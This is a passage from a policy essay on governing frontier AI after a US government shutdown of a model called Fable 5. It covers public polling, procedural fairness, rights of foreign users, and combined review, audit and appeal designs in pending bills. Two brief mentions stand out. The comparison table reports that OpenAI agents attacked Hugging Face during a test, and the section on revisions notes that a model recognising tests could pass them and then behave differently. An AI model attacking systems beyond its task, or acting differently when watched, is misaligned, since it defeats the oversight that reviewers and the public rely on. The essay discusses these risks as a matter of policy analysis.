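| Vigers and Lall | Should it write rules for AI companies? | 54% |
| Fox News, May 2026 | Should it have a great deal of responsibility? | 51% |
| Verasight, June 2026 | Should it have the final say in safety disputes with companies? | 49% |
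| Vigers and Lall | Should it test systems before release? | 48% |
| Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* | Do you trust "the U.S." to regulate AI effectively? | 44% |
| Verasight, June 2026 | Do you trust it more than Anthropic to judge whether the model is safe? | 30% |
| Pew Research Center, February 2026 | Do you have at least some confidence in it to regulate AI effectively? | 25% |

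The 81% figure is the least useful for judging the Fable 5 order. The survey question was about a risk that somebody had already found, but Anthropic and the government disagreed about whether the risk was serious. The question also had no "not sure" option. When Verasight asked about disputes and offered that option, 49% supported the government, 15% supported the companies and 35% were unsure.

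Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) found that only 14% of respondents trusted Anthropic more than the government to judge the model, while 56% said they weren't familiar enough with the situation. Republicans preferred the government by 38% to 9%, and Democrats also trusted the government more than Anthropic. Pew found that three quarters of Democrats have little confidence in the government, but people can distrust both sides and still prefer one.

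The two Pew questions differ in wording and date. The first is about trust in "the U.S.", which people may take to mean the whole country, and the second is about confidence in its government. Pew asked the first in March 2025, according to The Next Web (2026), so opinion might have worsened in the 11 months before it asked the second. But even before either question, in August 2024, only 29% had at least some confidence in the government, so the wording probably explains most of the gap.

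Verasight also tested the effect of naming a politician, in a question on a different subject. It told a random half of its respondents that Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed making AI companies transfer 50% of their stock to a public fund, and told the rest that "a Senator" had. Support was 64% with his name and 69% without it, a gap that could be due to chance. The gap was larger among Republicans, at 48% with his name and 59% without it. A question about government reviews would probably get different answers if it mentioned President Trump.

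### Other countries

By world standards, Americans have unusually little trust in their government to regulate AI. Stanford HAI (2026), which compares surveys from more than 30 countries, finds that this trust is highest in Southeast Asia and lower in North America and Europe. In Britain, 84% worry that the government will put the technology sector's needs ahead of the public's when it regulates AI, according to polling reported by Global Government Forum.

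The best comparison comes from an experiment that Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) report in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. In December 2025, they questioned 14,239 people in seven countries. Each person compared nine pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, policing and war. The proposals varied randomly in three features: whether they aimed at safety or innovation, whether government authorities or technology firms would develop them, and whether they would apply nationally or internationally. This random variation shows how much each feature changed people's choices.

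People chose safety proposals 12 percentage points more often than innovation proposals, but chose government proposals only about 3 points more often than company ones. The study's design understates both gaps. In about 43% of pairs, both proposals came from the same kind of author, so those choices couldn't show which kind people preferred. Even when the authors differed, people chose the government's proposal only about 53% of the time.

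The small average hides differences between countries. People in China, Germany, the UK and the US preferred governments to write the rules. Brazilians slightly preferred companies, and Indians and South Africans had no clear preference. International rules were popular everywhere except in China and the US, the two countries that lead in AI. People in China preferred national rules, and Americans had no clear preference.

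Trust in government made no significant difference to whether people thought AI needed regulation. This supports the distinction in the American polls between wanting rules and trusting the people who apply them.

### Would a fairer procedure help?

Lundgren and Tallberg varied who decides, but not whether the decision-maker publishes reasons or allows an appeal. No experiment appears to have tested how either affects people's acceptance of a decision about a frontier model, though research on other decisions gives a rough idea.

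In *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice* (1990), Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley gave students a work task and set them a target. Some students could give their opinion before the researchers set the target, some only afterwards, when it was too late to change it, and some not at all. Those who spoke beforehand thought the procedure fairest, but even those who spoke afterwards thought it fairer than the students with no say did.

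This helps anyone designing an appeals process, but it also shows that perceived legitimacy can differ from normative legitimacy. An agency could hold hearings that never change a decision and still seem fairer. Surveys alone would not reveal this, so somebody would also have to count how many decisions the hearings changed.

Openness can help too, even when it is partial. In *When Does Transparency Generate Legitimacy?* (2014), Jenny de Fine Licht, Daniel Naurin and colleagues gave people different descriptions of how representatives at a school had reached a decision. Representatives who met behind closed doors but justified their decision carefully afterwards gained legitimacy. Open meetings gained them more only when the discussion was close to an ideal debate. If the same holds for AI, a public explanation might have won the Fable 5 order some acceptance.

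However, Peter Esaiasson, Mikael Persson and colleagues concluded from a large number of experiments that people's acceptance of a decision depended far more on whether they liked the outcome than on how officials reached it (*Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance*, 2019). A hospital that lost its security tool in June would probably have stayed angry even after the fairest hearing. The better argument for fair procedure is that it catches mistakes, which would make it worth having even if it persuaded nobody.

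### Asking the public directly

Polls record what people think before they have had much reason to learn about a subject. Other exercises require more effort from participants. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, asked roughly 1,000 Americans what rules an AI system should follow. They chose a sample that resembled the adult population in age, sex, income and region. Participants could propose rules online and voted on one another's proposals. The organisers kept the rules that had broad support.

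According to *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), by Saffron Huang, Divya Siddarth and colleagues, about half of the public's list of principles overlapped with Anthropic's own, but the public's list put more weight on impartial answers and accessibility. The researchers trained a model on the public's list and found it less biased than a comparable model trained on Anthropic's, and about as capable. Anthropic did not adopt the whole list, but it later used a principle on disability rights from the exercise to train Claude 3.

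So the public had a small but real effect on a product. But the company chose the question and decided which answers to use. Unlike members of a citizens' assembly, participants voted without discussing the issues or hearing from experts. They also voted on how a chatbot should behave, which is an easier subject than how much risk of a cyberattack is worth accepting for a better model.

### People with no vote

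An American who lost Fable 5 in June could complain to a member of Congress, but a programmer in Nairobi had no representative there. Even if the programmer could sue in an American court, she would struggle to argue that the order violated her constitutional rights. The Supreme Court held in *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2020) that foreign citizens outside US territory have no such rights, though it acknowledged some exceptions in territory the United States controls.

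During the shutdown, the commentator Benedict Evans (2026) asked how a company outside the United States should think about building its business around a model that "could be turned off tomorrow". Such a company can switch to an open-weight model, but it cannot influence the decision to turn a model off.

Some philosophers think that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it, a view called the all-affected principle. This explains why it seems wrong for a town to vote to dump its sewage in a river that another town drinks from. Under the principle, the programmer in Nairobi has a claim to a say because the order took away a tool she used. Foreigners who never used Fable 5 but might suffer if an attacker used it also have a claim, and users like her and people at risk may want opposite decisions.

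The main objection to giving a vote to everyone a decision affects is that this includes far too many people. Robert Goodin argued in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007) that nobody can list the people a decision affects until they know what the decision is, so the list has to include everyone whom any possible decision might affect. He concluded that almost everybody in the world would get a vote on almost everything. He was willing to accept that in principle, but he also considered substitutes, such as compensating outsiders for harm.

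Robert Nozick made a different objection to the principle in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). If four men propose to a woman, her answer affects all of them deeply, but nobody thinks the five should vote on whom she marries. Being affected by a decision doesn't give someone a right to make it if it properly belongs to someone else. The US government could make the same argument about American technology, although the argument is weaker when the government allows a model to be released and the model harms people abroad.

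A narrower principle gives a say only to those whom a law binds. The export order bound Anthropic, not the foreigners it was meant to keep out, so the principle has the odd result that the company had a claim to be heard but its foreign users did not.

The government could give foreign customers a say in these decisions without giving them a vote. It could notify them when there is time, publish its reasons and accept written objections. This would take little effort and would help officials learn what a shutdown does to a foreign hospital or bank. Foreign governments can also object to an American export order at the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, whose first session brought all 193 member states to Geneva in summer 2026, according to Brookings. The forum has no power to lift such an order.

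## Can the models be combined so that no one actor decides alone?

The models can be combined, and several designs published in 2026 try to do so by assigning testing, stop orders and appeals to different bodies. Most of these designs need laws that Congress has not passed. Several also rely on one small federal office at more than one stage, which would weaken the separation they are meant to create.

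### How each model does alone

The licence entries describe what a well-drafted law could do, since no country licenses frontier AI that way. The other entries describe practice in late 2026, mostly in the United States.

| Model | Lawful authority | Published rule | Independent evidence | Chance to contest | Results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-certification | Partial: a company may sell its product, but nobody asked it to accept risks for others | Partial: large developers in California publish frameworks but can rewrite them | No: the developer tests itself | No: people at risk cannot challenge a release beforehand | Mixed: OpenAI shelved one model, but its agents attacked Hugging Face during a test |
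| Third-party audit | Partial: the auditor borrows authority from a contract or statute | Partial: the client often writes the standard | Partial: the client usually picks and pays the auditor | Partial: the client can respond, but outsiders cannot | Poor in other industries when clients chose; little evidence for AI |
| Licence | Yes, if a legislature creates it | Yes, if the law sets out the criteria | Yes, if the authority has enough testers | Yes for developers, if the law provides an appeal | Unknown for frontier AI; drug approval kept out thalidomide but may have delayed useful drugs |
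| Access control by the developer | Partial: a company may choose its customers | Partial: Anthropic and OpenAI publish some criteria | No: the company judges applicants itself | Weak: a rejected applicant reapplies to the same company | Promising: early users found thousands of serious flaws, though repairs lag |
| Access control by the state | Disputed: export law may not cover a hosted model | No: the US threshold is classified | Unknown: officials published no evaluation | Weak: Anthropic had no published route of appeal | Unknown: officials have shown no harm that they prevented |

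Licensing looks like the strongest model partly because it exists mainly in proposals, where it is easy to assume that the authority has enough testers. A working licensing system would also need auditors to supply some of the evidence, courts to hear appeals, and developers that can act on the day they find a fault.

### Two published comparisons

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, April 2026) assesses six arrangements: American courts' use of software that predicts reoffending, the FDA's approval of medical devices that use AI, the EU AI Act, international nuclear inspections, the UK AI Security Institute and AI companies' voluntary commitments. Rost asks the same six questions about each, such as whether the people affected can challenge decisions and whether an outside body can halt the system, and rates each answer strong, adequate, strained or failing.

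The voluntary commitments were strained or failing on all six questions, the UK institute on four, the AI Act and the sentencing software on three, nuclear inspections on two and the FDA on one. Rost rated them all himself and warns that his sample cannot separate the effect of weak institutions from that of more capable AI. The FDA's good ratings are also weak evidence for licensing frontier models, because the agency mostly reviews narrow systems and had never authorised a generative one.

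Rost failed the UK institute on whether outsiders can halt the system but rated the voluntary commitments as only strained, which is odd because neither lets an outsider stop a release. He gave the companies credit for correcting themselves, and concedes that another reviewer could fail them too. None of his questions measures results, so an arrangement could score well and still let dangerous models through.

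*Beyond Training* (Ansari, September 2026) starts from technology rather than institutions. Ansari rated 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict a model while people are using it, on a scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". He relied on research and on documents from four vendors, and chose the more cautious rating when these sources disagreed. A second person rated seven of the 20 methods and gave five of them the same rating. Ansari then mapped the methods to four settings: national regulation, agreements between countries, industry self-regulation, and control by the cloud companies and marketplaces through which people reach models.

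A major provider already had the basic technology for 15 of the 20 methods in commercial use. But the methods work only if the company running the model cooperates and its users are not highly skilled attackers. This seriously weakens self-certification, because a company that runs its own controls can also switch them off. None of the methods was adequate against a state-level operator, so a government that controls a model also needs outsiders to check what it does.

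### Who would do what

Rasser wants Congress to create a review agency around CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre. The agency would review each frontier model for 30 days before release, and outside evaluators would check its findings. The remedy would depend on the danger, so a narrow jailbreak might require only a patch and monitoring. Rasser proposes fixed terms for the agency's leaders, protected funding and a requirement to put its findings in writing, all to help it resist pressure.

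The Atlantic Council analysis proposes keeping the existing agencies and dividing the work between them. CAISI would test models, and BIS, the export-control agency, could restrict a model only on the basis of a written finding from CAISI. The Commerce Department would publish the criteria, including how to distinguish a bug that a company can patch from a national emergency. Congress would then put them into law.

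*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes three steps. First, a company would publish who can stop a release, who answers for approving one, and how long it takes to build and to check a system, which it can do without anybody's agreement. Next, a contract would give an outside supervisor the power to stop the company. Finally, a law would make the arrangement permanent.

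| Design | Sets the standard | Checks | Stops a model | Hears appeals or objections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rasser | Congress | New agency, with outside validation | New agency, by temporary order | Courts |
| Atlantic Council | Commerce Department, then Congress | CAISI | BIS, on CAISI's written finding | A procedure set out in the published criteria; courts enforce the statute |
| Rosenbacke and colleagues | The company, at first | Outside supervisor | A named person in the company; later the supervisor too | The person deciding, who answers internal warnings in writing |

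The last design mainly protects an employee who thinks a release is too dangerous, so a company that thinks an order is too strict would have to challenge it some other way, such as in court.

In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Just Security, 2026), Martin and Kelly argue that the development and release of frontier AI can be constrained in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. For example, a rule could bar test agents from any internet connection. An auditor could check compliance from network records much more easily than she could check whether a model is "safe". Someone would still have to write such limits, enforce them and hear companies' objections.

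### Limits on emergency orders

Under Rasser's plan, the agency could respond to a credible and acute threat by opening a 72-hour emergency review and then issuing a temporary order. Independent experts would have to validate the finding, and the agency would have to issue a written determination within 30 days. If it missed a deadline, the order would lapse.

The Atlantic Council analysis proposes requiring the government to produce a written finding before it suspends public access to a model. Committees in both chambers of Congress would receive the finding within 48 hours. The suspension order would expire after 30 days unless the government renewed it with new evidence.

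Neither 30-day limit would have shortened the Fable 5 shutdown, which lasted 18 days. The written finding would have mattered more, because the Atlantic Council version has to show "broad, ongoing harm", and nobody has publicly shown that Fable 5 was causing any. But the same wording could stop officials from acting on a dangerous model until it had hurt somebody. Rasser's standard of a "credible, acute" threat would let officials act earlier but give them more discretion, so the independent validation is essential.

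The two offices in the Atlantic Council's division of work are also not fully independent of each other, because CAISI and BIS both belong to the Commerce Department. A commerce secretary who wanted to restrict a company could press one office for the finding and tell the other to act on it. Rasser's separate agency would avoid that problem, but it would both judge the danger and issue the order, so independent checks would have to come from his outside validators and the courts.

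### Ten days before a release

Suppose Congress combined these proposals and added two protections. The agency, instead of the company, chooses a second team to repeat an auditor's test, and a technical panel with security clearance hears appeals. In this hypothetical system, a published rule requires review of any model that can break into a defended company network without human help, and a developer plans to release a model on day 10.

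On day 0, the company's auditor switches off the model's safeguards and has it try to break into a test network 20 times. It succeeds four times. The auditor must report the result to both the agency and the executive responsible for the release within 24 hours, so the company cannot keep it secret. The executive could postpone the release on her own authority, but she believes the company's filters will block such attacks.

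The agency opens a 72-hour review on day 1. It gives the company the evidence and sends in the second team, which it pays from a common fund. The team gets the same result and also finds a way around the filters.

On day 4 the agency forbids the public release for up to 30 days. The developer may still give the model to selected software vendors so they can look for flaws in their own products. The agency publishes the model's name, the kind of ability it found, the law it is using and the date the order ends. It keeps the attack method secret but explains it to the developer, and the congressional committees receive the full finding by day 6.

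The company appeals on day 5, arguing that models already on sale can do the same. The order stays in force while the panel takes up to seven days to decide. On day 12 the panel finds that no public model got into the test network, so it upholds the order. But it finds the order too broad and lets the company release a version that cannot use network tools. Most customers therefore get the model two days late. The company can still take the rest of the order to court.

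By day 20 the company has built a better filter. Both teams fail to get around it, and on day 26 the agency clears the full model on condition that the company reports any new bypass. If the agency had done nothing by day 34, the order would have lapsed. To extend it, the agency would have needed new evidence and a judge's approval.

If the second team had failed to reproduce the auditor's result, the agency would have closed the review on day 4 and the release would have gone ahead on time. A discovery on day 9 would be harder to handle, because the company could release the model before the 72-hour emergency review ended. The law would need to hold the release automatically until then. A single auditor could then delay any release by three days, which is probably acceptable if the hold can't be repeated without new evidence.

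### Would it be too slow?

Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, an essay by a former White House official, points out that developers recover much of a model's cost in the few months before competitors catch up. If that period lasts 120 days, a 30-day delay uses up a quarter of it. The essay also argues that companies need real customers in order to improve their safeguards, so a long delay can also postpone some safety work.

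A review need not add 30 days if it runs alongside the company's own final tests. Revisions are harder to review because there are so many. Rost recommends borrowing from the FDA's approach, which lets a medical device maker list in advance the changes it expects to make and how it will test them. The maker needs a new review only if it goes beyond the list. An AI developer could do the same for new languages or faster responses, but any change that improved the model's hacking skills would need a new review by the agency. A model that recognised the tests could still pass them and behave differently afterwards.

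### How many vetoes?

More reviewers catch more dangerous models but also block more safe ones. Suppose one reviewer stops 60% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. The next two rows of the table add two equally good reviewers whose mistakes are unrelated, and the last row assumes that all three always agree.

| Arrangement | Dangerous models stopped | Safe models stopped |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 60% | 10% |
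| Three reviewers, any one can stop a release | 94% | 27% |
| Three reviewers, two must agree | 65% | 3% |
| Three reviewers who always agree | 60% | 10% |

Giving every reviewer a veto makes sense if a dangerous model would do enormous harm and a delay would do little. Requiring two reviewers to agree before a long delay holds up far fewer safe models, but it also misses most of the additional dangerous models that individual vetoes would catch. The invented case combines the two rules. One auditor can start a three-day review, but a longer delay requires the second team to confirm the result. Confirming is easier than reviewing from scratch because the team repeats a known attack instead of searching for one.

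### Who is to blame when everybody approved?

If a model causes harm after several bodies have reviewed it, the company can point to the auditor's report, the auditor can say the company limited access, and the agency can say it relied on both. Boeing and the FAA also shared certification work, which made it easier for MCAS to escape proper scrutiny.

Rosenbacke and colleagues want companies to record, before each important decision, who supplied the evidence, who objected, who decided, and whether anyone could still reverse the decision. A supervisor would read the full record, and the public would see a summary naming the person who decided. The objectors' names would stay secret so that a junior employee could object without being punished.

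A named executive may refuse every risky release to protect herself. To prevent this, the paper proposes that a later investigation judge her decision by what she knew and how she treated warnings, not by how it turned out. This standard is sensible but hard to maintain after a disaster. Naming one person can also let the rest of the company off too lightly if managers below her filtered the information she received.

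### The same experts everywhere

As the last row of the table shows, three bodies may be no better than one if they hire from the same small group of specialists and use the same tests, because they will tend to miss the same dangers. The shortage of testers makes this likely for some years. The agency could ask the second team to design some tests of its own as well as repeating the auditor's.

If one office does the testing and also approves the outside testers, whoever controls that office can influence every result. CAISI is the clearest example of this problem. Rasser would build his agency around it, the Atlantic Council analysis would have it do the testing, and a bill in Congress would have it certify private verifiers. According to Hyperdimensional, senior officials dismissed a new head of CAISI within days of the appointment, and its staff were reportedly under a stop-work order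 for much of the spring.

Fixed terms may protect the agency less than Rasser hopes. In *Seila Law v. Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2020), the Supreme Court held that Congress could not stop the president from dismissing an agency's single director at will. A commission or an outside panel might have more protection. Still, the safest course is to assume that a president can replace the agency's leaders, and to make sure other people can see its evidence.

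Ordinary citizens could also take part. *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes a council of 100 randomly chosen Americans who would serve for two years after three months of training. They would choose three sets of rules for AI behaviour, and companies that wanted federal contracts would have to adopt one. A similar council could decide how much risk the licensing standard allows, which is a question of values as much as expertise. But experts from government and industry would write the training material, so the same few people could still influence the result. Critics of the agency and the companies should also be allowed to brief the members.

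The objection to any new agency is that somebody may misuse it. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues make avoiding that risk one of their five conditions for government action. Rasser replies that officials already restrict models without a proper agency, as the Fable 5 shutdown showed. On the evidence of 2026, his argument is stronger, provided the new law also limits the export powers officials used in June. Otherwise, officials could bypass the agency.

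### What Congress is considering

Of the pending bills, the FRONTIER Act comes closest to a combined system. Companies would write plans for managing severe risks, independent verifiers would review the plans, and the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders. It was introduced on 23 July as a separate bill drawn from a much larger draft, the Great American AI Act (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*).

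Under that June draft, CAISI would certify the verifiers, who would audit the largest developers twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Developers would report serious incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives were in imminent danger. The draft would also give CAISI a basis in law and authorise $100 million a year for it from 2027 to 2029, as FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reported. An authorisation only permits spending, so Congress would still have to appropriate the money.

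The draft would also have imposed a three-year block on state laws about how companies build AI models. This matters for the separation of powers because a state attorney general can still sue a developer when federal officials do nothing, as California's did in November. In September, more than a dozen groups asked the Senate to preserve the states' right to go further than federal law. Their letter, published by ARI (2026), an advocacy group, also called for government standards and mandatory independent audits.

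Lori Trahan's rewrite of the bill would partly achieve this. It would override only state laws weaker than the federal one, according to a Politico report cited by Lau and colleagues, and add audits of AI systems that help build their successors. Jay Obernolte, her Republican co-author, had not agreed to the changes by 1 December.

The bill is before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote on a combined package in December, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Other parts of the original draft had cleared the House Science Committee in July, but none had reached the floor by mid-September. All of these bills, like the American AI Security Act, lapse on 3 January if Congress has not passed them. Frank Pallone, a Democrat, is then in line to lead Energy and Commerce, according to *Energy and Commerce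 Committee Faces New Direction After Midterm Elections* (Keith, 2026).

Other proposals contain individual parts of a combined system. The AI Incident Reporting Act would require the Commerce Department to tell congressional leaders about serious incidents, De Mooy notes. The Senate negotiators' draft, which would let the government block unsafe models, would also give AI companies a duty of care, according to Stan. Broadband Breakfast reports that Pramila Jayapal's charter plan, which she has not introduced as a bill, would require executives to certify safety every quarter under penalty of perjury, and that a council of state attorneys general would advise the new federal authority.

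Both parties have shown some interest. Democratic Senator John Hickenlooper wants strong requirements for outside evaluation, and Republican Senator Ted Cruz hopes for common ground on catastrophic risk, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*. In September, Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their own AI bill, according to Solender (2026) in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*.

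President Trump is a bigger obstacle. He has resisted anything that might slow the industry and encouraged it to police itself, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). The accord he signed with the companies in September divides some of the work, but the Cato Institute notes that it leaves open when the government may intervene, on what grounds and with which tools.
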